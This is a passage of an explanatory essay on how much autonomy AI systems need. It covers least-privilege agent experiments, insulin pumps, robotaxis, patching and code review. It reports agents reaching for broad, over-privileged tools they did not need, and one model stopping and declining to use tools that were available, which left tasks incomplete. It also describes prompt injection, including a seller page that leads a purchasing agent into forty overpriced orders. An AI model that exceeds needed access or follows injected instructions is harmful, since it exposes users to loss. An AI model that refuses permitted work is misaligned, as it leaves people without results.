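Researchers could help decide between these views by giving one general agent and a team of narrow services the same model, computing budget and jobs. Some of the jobs would have to be ones that the services' designers had never seen. The researchers would then compare completed jobs, human time spent and harmful mistakes. The results would favour Drexler's view if the narrow team did as well on the unfamiliar jobs, and Gwern's if it kept falling behind on them even as models improved.

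### What agents lose when their permissions shrink

Experiments on "least privilege", the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, provide part of that comparison. Much of this work responds to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. CaMeL, a 2025 design, restricts how data from untrusted sources flows into sensitive actions, so a stranger's email cannot determine who receives a payment. Researchers test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated services with planted attacks.

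Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, extended AgentDojo to test a tighter restriction that permits only the exact operations a user's request implies. Their system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed an amount, swapped a tool or skipped a condition. But they assume that each request is unambiguous, like "Transfer $100 to Bob", which excludes requests like "sort out my finances".

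*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three narrow and three broad tools in each of 544 scenarios. To answer a question about a meeting, for example, an agent might read only the calendar or search the whole workspace, including mail and files. Any of the six tools could complete the task, yet six of the eleven models used a broad tool prematurely in more than 30 percent of scenarios, often after a narrow tool had returned a temporary error. Gwern's proof requires an agent to recognize when extra power is unnecessary, and these agents do not do so reliably.

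In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models to measure the downsides of restraint. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the ordinary personnel system, which checks the change and keeps a log, or write directly to the database. The first call to each narrow tool, such as the personnel system, fails and the second works. They compared agents given no guidance with agents given both an instruction to use the least privilege and labels showing how powerful each tool was.

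| Model | Completed, no guidance | Completed, with guidance | Completed with narrow tools only, no guidance | Completed with narrow tools only, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% | 76.1% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.4% | 98.7% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 53.9% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 66.7% | 82.0% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.8% | 87.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
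| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.0% | 90.4% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 68.2% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.9% | 23.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Guidance lowered completion by about five points for Kimi and Qwen3.5-397B, while DeepSeek completed many more tasks with it. Llama's completion fell 28 points, but it often responded to an error by calling tools that did not exist. Across the other seven models, average completion rose only from 74 to 75 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored low, because it usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often explaining that it had chosen not to use the more powerful tools.

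Guidance therefore has little downside for most of these models. But the narrow tools were always sufficient, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a task needs a broad one. The agents also kept access to the broad tools throughout, and most still used one in many scenarios.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much exposure software can remove by restricting agents' permissions, giving riskier permissions more weight. He used 600 task descriptions from a fictional six-department company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions the task needs. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions reduced exposure by 27.9 percent compared with granting all 15. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4 percent.

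However, that model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of the test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11 percent, but it granted an unnecessary permission in 42 percent, against 23 percent for the smaller model. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10 percent of tasks, and neither model met that standard. Some of the 84.4 percent came from removing permissions that the tasks needed.

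No agent carried out Noyan's tasks, so 21 percent isn't a measured failure rate. A missing permission only delays a task if somebody is available to grant it, and in that case a wider range of actions than the predicted needs is helpful but not required. If nobody is available, the task fails.

### Freelance work in a well-equipped workspace

AI would have to do many kinds of job to have a large effect on economic growth. Freelance projects are a useful test of this breadth because they vary so much. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including product animations, apartment layouts, a web game and an interactive dashboard. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI receives a written brief and a folder of input files, and returns finished files. Evaluators judge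 whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index launched in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. These projects don't require access to a client's accounts or live systems, and at launch the instructions told agents not to ask questions. An AI can therefore do about two fifths of this varied work with a brief, a folder of files and a good workspace.

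The workspace must allow a wide range of actions. At launch, agents could run commands, edit files and generate images, speech and video. Some also had a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, but it ran Linux, so they could not use Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360. Brand and Burnham report that the developers later added software and extended the one-hour time limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only about 4 percent of projects. Missing tools therefore explain only part of the early failures. The later gains came from both newer models and better workspaces, and the published scores don't separate their effects.

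The index cannot show whether other freelance work needs access to the client's systems, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve testing a client's live services, dealing with the client or working in a team. They also excluded whole categories, such as customer support and project management, and the final projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Not every excluded category needs more access. They left out content writing, for instance, because AI could already do many of its projects.

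When the work produces a file, the client can usually handle the last step. If installing a finished web game takes the client half an hour, that is less than 2 percent of the 28.9 hours that an average project takes a professional, so giving the AI access to the client's website would save very little. In customer support, by contrast, an AI agent answering a question about a missing parcel has to look up the order and perhaps issue a refund. A person who did those things for it would be doing most of the job.

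### Booking a trip, all at once or step by step

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to arrange a two-day trip to Lisbon. The agent has to read the calendar, search travel sites, pay the airline, pay the hotel, add the bookings to the calendar and email the people affected by the trip. If each step takes five minutes, the job takes half an hour. Granting all six permissions at the start leaves each one open for 30 minutes, or 180 permission-minutes. Granting each permission only for its own step reduces the total to 30. The agent performs the same range of actions either way, but an attacker who took control of it could do much less at any moment if permissions were granted step by step.

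This sum wrongly treats all permissions as equal. An agent that can send mail in the traveller's name could ask colleagues for money, so a wide range of actions can give it resources that nobody meant to grant. Payment is even riskier, because an agent that can make transfers could empty an account in five minutes. Under OAuth, the usual method for giving one online service access to another, a bank can ask the traveller to approve transfers in general, but not a single payment of €180 to a particular airline. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends limiting the details of each action as well as the list of tools. For this trip, a limit could fix the recipient and amount of each payment, or let the agent see when the traveller is busy but not why.

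Sharma and colleagues argue that people asked to approve every action can't realistically check a stream of technical requests and will switch to automatic approval. In their system the traveller approves one precise instruction, such as "book the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on 12 May if it costs less than €200, and put it in my calendar". Each service works out from that instruction which request it should receive. The airline signs its price electronically, so the agent can't alter it on the way to the bank. If the fare is €180, the bank accepts a payment of €180 to the airline and asks the traveller about anything else, and no permission remains after the booking.

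Now suppose the airline sends a security code before it will confirm the booking, and nobody thought to include this in the instruction. The agent could get the code from the traveller's email or from their text messages. Either permission would be enough, and neither is clearly smaller. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds such ties, where a task has more than one minimal set of permissions, in 29.8 to 33.3 percent of tasks in Microsoft's system but only 3.2 percent in Google's. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. A traveller who is awake can choose one in a few seconds. If the traveller is asleep, the agent with access to everything books the flight, while the agent with step-by-step permissions has to wait and may lose the fare.

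## Which benefits need AI to act faster than a person can approve?

A driverless car has to brake without asking permission, because it would hit whatever is in front of it while it waited. An AI booking a flight can usually wait for approval, since a traveller who sleeps through the request can book another flight in the morning. People also leave some AI systems unsupervised on projects that take days, but they do so because of the length of the work rather than the need to act quickly.

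### The response-time rule

Before a person can approve an action, the request has to arrive and the person has to be free to look at it. The answer then has to travel back. Approval is therefore impossible when

sending + waiting + deciding + returning > the time in which the action still helps.

A request for approval and the reply usually travel quickly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that a message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the company's US staff. But a car going 17 miles per hour covers 25 feet a second, so it would travel more than 7 feet while the two messages were in transit, and another 50 feet if the person took two seconds to decide.

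A Waymo car was travelling at that speed in Santa Monica when it braked and hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a remote worker in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later gave the car directions to the kerb. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) concludes that driverless vehicles need considerable autonomy, partly because they have no time to consult a human controller before avoiding an accident.

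Whether a person has time to approve what an AI does depends on the particular action rather than the whole system. A self-driving car may have half a second to brake for a child but several minutes to find a way round a fallen tree, so a person could approve the detour but not the braking. Approval also takes longer when many machines need an answer at once, so a process that is fast enough on an ordinary day can be too slow in an emergency.

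### Automated insulin delivery

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, and many people with type 2 diabetes also need to inject it. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years. Too much causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion, unconsciousness and sometimes death.

An automated insulin delivery system consists of a sensor, a dosing algorithm and a pump. The sensor sits under the skin and sends a new glucose reading every few minutes. The algorithm runs on a phone or on the pump and sets how much insulin to deliver. In one common method, model predictive control, the software predicts how glucose would change over the next few hours at different rates of insulin flow, picks the rate that should keep glucose closest to the target, and repeats the calculation when a new reading arrives. The software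 is far simpler than a language model, and the only action it can take is to change the flow of insulin.

Nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. If the dose was too large, the system can stop the flow, but the patient may still have to eat sugar. Designers therefore build in limits, such as a maximum rate and a rule that stops delivery when glucose is low or about to become low. If a pump holding 160 units has a maximum rate of 3 units an hour, a faulty sensor reading could make it deliver at most a quarter of a unit of unneeded insulin in five minutes, although a fault that lasted all night could still be dangerous.

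The system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. A patient who is awake could answer each request in time, so the response-time rule allows approval during the day, even if few people would put up with it. At night, the patient would have to wake up 96 times in eight hours. Glucose keeps changing while people sleep, so much of the benefit requires unsupervised action.

Researchers in Cambridge tested a fully automatic insulin delivery system on 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. Each participant spent 20 days on the system and 20 days on conventional insulin therapy, in random order. The review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that their glucose was in the target range (3.9 to 10 millimoles per litre) 52.8 percent of the time with the system and 37.7 percent without it, a difference of about three and a half hours a day.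 Time in hypoglycaemia fell from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. One participant had a severe episode during the automated period, but the algorithm wasn't running at the time. Most participants said they spent less time managing their diabetes.

During conventional therapy, participants wore a sensor but couldn't see its readings, so the trial can't separate the benefit of automatic dosing from the benefit of knowing one's glucose level. A larger trial, described in the protocol *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, should separate them better. It is designed to compare 122 people on the automatic system with 122 who inject insulin themselves and also have a glucose sensor, over 26 weeks. For automated delivery in general, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials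 with 786 participants and found a gain of 22 percentage points in time in range, or more than five hours a day.

Meals are the hardest part of insulin dosing to automate, particularly in type 1 diabetes. Many systems adjust insulin automatically between meals but rely on the patient to enter carbohydrates before eating. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a trial at a residential camp in which 16 adolescents tried three versions of an open-source system for three days each, including one that received no information about meals. Average time in range was between 80 and 83 percent with all three versions, and there were no serious adverse events. The trial was too small to detect modest differences between the versions.

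A harder test gave less impressive results. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, adults with type 1 diabetes ate a standard meal without giving themselves insulin for it, and researchers followed them for eight hours. Time in range was 40 percent with standard insulin and 49 percent with a faster kind, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures cover only the hours around one meal, so they aren't comparable with averages over several days.

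Injected insulin takes time to work, and an automatic system doesn't begin to respond to a meal until glucose has started to rise. The patient knows about the meal before the sensor can detect it, and can give the system this missing information a few times a day without approving any doses.

### Robotaxis and their approved area

A Waymo car can steer, brake and accelerate with nobody at the wheel, but only in approved places and on approved types of road. The California DMV requires a manufacturer to certify at least 50,000 miles of autonomous testing on public roads throughout the intended area before it can apply to deploy driverless cars there. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's area from parts of the state's big cities to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, as CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

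In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. They don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software has low confidence about something, it sends them a question, and they can answer or suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) says the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds" and that the software usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. The software can also reject the advice. The staff cannot drive the car, except that specially trained staff can move a stopped car off a high-speed road at 2 miles per hour. When Waymo wrote the letter, nobody had done this outside training.

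Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles, so outsiders can't tell how much of the driving depends on human advice.

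Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had. They had 0.67 injury crashes of any severity per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. The human figure includes an adjustment for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be roughly 74 percent.

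An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, supports the direction of these results. It examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The difference was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports as limitations that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study and often drove empty, which lowers the number of people a crash can injure.

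These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from fast reactions, since software also doesn't drink, text or get tired. But a taxi that needed approval to brake could not operate. A human safety driver who watched the road the whole time could intervene quickly enough, but then the taxi would not be driverless, so this benefit requires the AI to act unsupervised.

A regulator can restrict a fast system after it makes mistakes, as California did in November 2026. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a Bay Area freeway, and a day later another used the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended its freeway trips elsewhere. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its cars. The company had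 counted eleven closed-lane incidents in about six weeks, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

California restricted where driverless cars may operate but let them drive unsupervised on city streets. This preserves most of the service but makes long trips slower. Having a person remotely approve each manoeuvre would hardly have been practical, because a car at 65 miles per hour travels 95 feet a second.

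### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion.

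Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. In the first few hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above usual, and at 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, for a total of at least 53 hours. The cars drove on after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

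Nobody has published the number of requests, but an example shows how quickly a queue can grow. If 70 people each take ten seconds per request, they can answer 420 a minute. At 400 requests a minute, they keep up, and the delay is a matter of seconds. If requests rise by a quarter, to 500 a minute, the queue grows by 80 every minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait almost six minutes.

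Much of the harm fell on other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. But approval delays don't explain every problem. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, and the city finds it hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

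Waymo has since reduced its cars' dependence on approval. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information so that they send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests alerts its staff. The company describes the old confirmation requests as a precaution from its early days, when it had fewer cars. Stopping to wait for approval is not always the cautious choice, because a car stopped at a junction can block an ambulance.

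If no remote worker responds to a request, driverless trucks operated by the company Aurora instead carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Aurora, 2026). This protects the truck's surroundings only if there is somewhere to pull over, which there may not be on a city street in a traffic jam.

Human confirmation can also be wrong. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone. It would have been better for the car to stay stopped, but this case doesn't show that its software handles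 school buses well without help. Austin's school district has reported several such incidents, and Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update in December 2025.

### Software flaws and the price of haste

Software defence usually allows more time. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says that word leaked early and many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain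 elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

There were hours or days to act in this case, so an engineer who needs twenty minutes to approve an update can do it in time, but one who is away for a long weekend may not. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, gained some time by temporarily limiting access to their sites. An AI can also test the update on a copy of the website before the engineer decides. Unsupervised patching is helpful but not required for an organisation with engineers on call. A small shop with no technical staff gains more, because its website may otherwise stay vulnerable for months.

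Acting faster also has a price, because an update can break the system it is meant to protect. A review that takes h hours is worth the delay if

r × h × L < q × D

where r is the chance of a successful attack in each hour of delay, L the loss from an attack, q the chance that the review catches an update that would have caused an outage, and D the cost of that outage. Suppose an attack would cost $1 million and an outage $500,000, and the review has a 2 percent chance of preventing an outage. The review is then worth $10,000. If the chance of attack is 0.1 percent an hour, a four-hour delay costs only $4,000, so the company should wait. If word of the flaw has leaked and the chance rises to 1 percent an hour, the delay costs $40,000, and the company should install the update at once.

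In November 2026 a week of outages affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that such patching can itself cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to patching, the only one of these outages with a known link to it. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected. The week therefore gives one clear example of rushed patching causing an outage, but no good estimate of how often this happens.

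An operator can limit the harm from faulty updates without reviewing each one by having the software install it on a few servers first and restore the old version if those servers fail. This works because an update, unlike the theft of customers' data, can usually be reversed.

### Narrow actions and fixed limits

Insulin systems and robotaxis combine long unsupervised operation with a short list of actions, and automatic patching can work in the same way.

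| | Insulin system | Robotaxi | Automatic patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in which the action helps | Minutes | Under a second to avoid some crashes | Hours or days |
| Actions available | Change the insulin flow | Steer, brake, accelerate | Install an update, restore the old version |
| Limits set in advance | Maximum rate, stop when glucose is low | Approved places and types of road | Official updates only, a few servers first |
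| What nobody can undo | Insulin already delivered | Injuries | Data stolen before the update |
| Unsupervised duration | Required, especially at night | Required | Helpful |

People still control these systems, but they do it before the system acts. A doctor who sets a maximum insulin rate approves thousands of later doses at once. This is reasonable because the doses are similar, so a trial can show how well the algorithm chooses them. Repetition also lets Waymo compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

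A system with few possible actions can still face many kinds of situations. Robotaxis have only a few controls, but they encounter construction zones, police hand signals and power cuts, and their notable failures in 2025 and 2026 came from situations like these. Limiting a robotaxi's speed or location doesn't enable it to interpret a police officer's gesture. An insulin system faces less variety, although exercise, illness and a failing sensor can all make its predictions less accurate.

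Fixed limits don't make every action harmless either. Insulin systems, robotaxis and autonomous weapons that intercept incoming missiles all need to take actions that nobody can undo. A limit on dose or speed reduces the harm from a single mistake, but thousands of machines that run the same software can still make the same mistake.

Cyberattacks may be the hardest case for this pattern. If an attacker's AI can move through a company's network in minutes, the defenders may not have time to approve each response. The company could let its own AI disconnect any machine that behaves suspiciously, a single action that staff can reverse in the morning. But it may have to exempt machines that can't be offline overnight, such as a hospital's patient monitors, and those still need a person on call.

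## Which benefits need long work without human checks?

An insulin pump can't wait for approval because the patient's glucose changes in the meantime. Most programming, research and office work can wait, but people leave AI unsupervised on it because their own attention is scarce. Every approval uses some of the human time that the AI was supposed to save, and an engineer who has to spend all day watching an agent do a day's work saves no time.

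### The ceiling on the speed-up

Suppose a task used to take a person 10 hours. An agent now does it in one hour, and the person spends two hours reviewing the result. The job takes three hours in total, so it is 3.3 times faster. A better agent could cut its one hour to almost nothing, but the two hours of review would remain, so no agent could make the job more than five times faster. In general,

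greatest possible speed-up = 1/f

where f is the share of the original time that people still have to spend. Here f is 2/10. Doubling the agent's speed would raise the speed-up from 3.3 to 4, while halving the review time would raise it to 5 and lift the ceiling to 10.

The person can get closer to the ceiling by doing something else while the agent works. If she has to watch it, each task takes three hours of her time, and she finishes 3.3 tasks in the 10 hours that one used to take. If she can leave several agents running while she reviews, each task takes her only two hours, and she finishes five. The longer the agent runs, the more this matters. If it needed eight hours per task, watching it would cancel the whole gain, but she could still finish five tasks by leaving the agents to run alone.

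### How much review is worth its cost

Reviewing less raises the ceiling but lets more mistakes through. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe this trade-off with a formula for the average cost of an action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors spread when other actions also go unreviewed. The first term is the cost of review and the second is the expected harm.

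Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate how errors spread using the example of an agent that buys supplies for a manufacturer. A seller's web page includes an instruction to treat a rival's offers as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page once would have placed one bad order.

To find the cheapest share of unreviewed actions, we set the slope of T to zero. The slope is −c + h + 2βha, which gives

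a* = (c − h)/(2βh)

If the harm is 0.3 times the cost of review and β is 1.5, then a* is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, so the operator should review about 22 percent of actions. If the harm rises to 0.8 times the cost of review, a* falls to 0.08, so the operator should review about 92 percent. If the harm is at least the cost of review, the operator should review everything.

In the first case, the average cost at the best setting is 0.73c, compared with c for reviewing everything and 0.75c for reviewing nothing, so the remaining reviews save almost nothing. The saving is small partly because the model treats all actions alike. A sensible operator would review the riskiest actions, where reviews would save more. Darapaneni and colleagues also point out that the law may require a human decision for some actions whatever the cost, and recommend a separate level of autonomy for each class of action.

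The model is conceptual. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters, and they call for measuring h and β in a real deployment. Small changes in these values matter. For example, raising h from 0.3c to c/3 lowers a* from 0.78 to 0.67.

### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's February 2026 study shows how much unsupervised time people were giving agents early in the year. It used the sample of nearly a million tool calls, which covers many kinds of agent but doesn't show which calls belong to the same job. It also used data from Claude Code, where the company can follow a whole session and time each turn.

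The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, but the very longest turns nearly doubled, to over 45 minutes, by early January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. But the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people went back to work after the holidays, so part of the trend reflects who was using the tool and for what.

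Supervision depended on the difficulty of the work as well as the user's experience. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Claude Code's reasons for stopping suggest how much time more authority could save. Of its stops, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches, 13 percent to clarify a vague request, 12 percent to get missing credentials or access, and 11 percent to get approval. Wider permissions might have prevented the last two, which make up less than a quarter of the total. An agent could also choose an approach without asking, but this saves time only if the user would have chosen the same one.

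Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes, so this doesn't show that intervening less improved the results.

The study covered one company's models, and software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Software is unusually easy to test, so people in law or medicine may be slower to let agents work unchecked.

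### Week-long tasks and real research

Models can now do much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released a year earlier, was nearly five hours, so the length has grown about eightfold.

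METR's measure requires a model to succeed only half the time, and a 50 percent success rate can halve the ceiling on the speed-up. If the person in the first example spends two hours reviewing each attempt and rejects half of them, each accepted result takes four hours of review, and the ceiling falls from 5 to 2.5. If an automatic test rejects the failures before she sees them, the ceiling stays at 5.

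Human hours are also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

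The longest tasks that models can do mostly have a clear test of success. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's researchers get more modest results from agents than the week-long tasks would suggest. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79 percent of the time but failed at writing the code that runs finished models 75 percent of the time. These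 tasks probably depend more than METR's on the company's own systems and on what a particular researcher wants.

Longer tasks also needed more help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over an earlier six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A four-hour cap on unsupervised work would have made little difference to many of those tasks. Monitoring a training run is different, because the benefit is that nobody has to watch it.

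### From more code to more software

Finished tasks become a benefit only when somebody can use them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before accepting it. By April 2026 developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 percent of them as written by AI.

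Other changes at the company may explain part of this increase. He and colleagues compared AI users with coworkers in the same month and estimate that AI multiplied users' output by 1.46. The multiplier could be as high as 2.09 if AI also caused the rest of the increase, which reached all developers at once in early 2026. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

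Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers filled the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 percent. In the delegation-cost model, the company raised a, the share of work that no human reviews, from 0.11 to 0.32.

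The number of pull requests with a human reviewer's comments rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level (3.1 × 21/39). If the company had kept its old standard of comments on 39 percent of pull requests, and reviewers could not have commented on any more than they did, total output would have grown to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level instead of 3.1.

The extra code did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. Their results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but provide little evidence about slow damage.

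Human review is also less common elsewhere when automation is heavy. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, but the rate fell below 30 percent for contributors the paper calls fleet operators. This group's rate was already about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so automation explains only part of the difference.

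A count of pull requests doesn't show whether customers received new or better software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

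| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for review. In their model, if AI produced unlimited code while human effort at the next stage stayed the same, output at that stage would rise only by a factor of

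(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ measures how strongly the stage's output responds to having more code. If θ is 0.8, the limit is about 1.7. This is much lower than the ceiling of 5 in the first example, because that example lets the person spend all the time she saves on reviewing more work.

More new apps also appeared in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between the two. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for themselves. Counting releases can understate the benefit too, since each release may contain more improvements than before.

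AI research may be turning more of its extra code into results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by a figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Even the top of that range is far below a 17-fold increase in code.

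### Will checking limit the whole economy?

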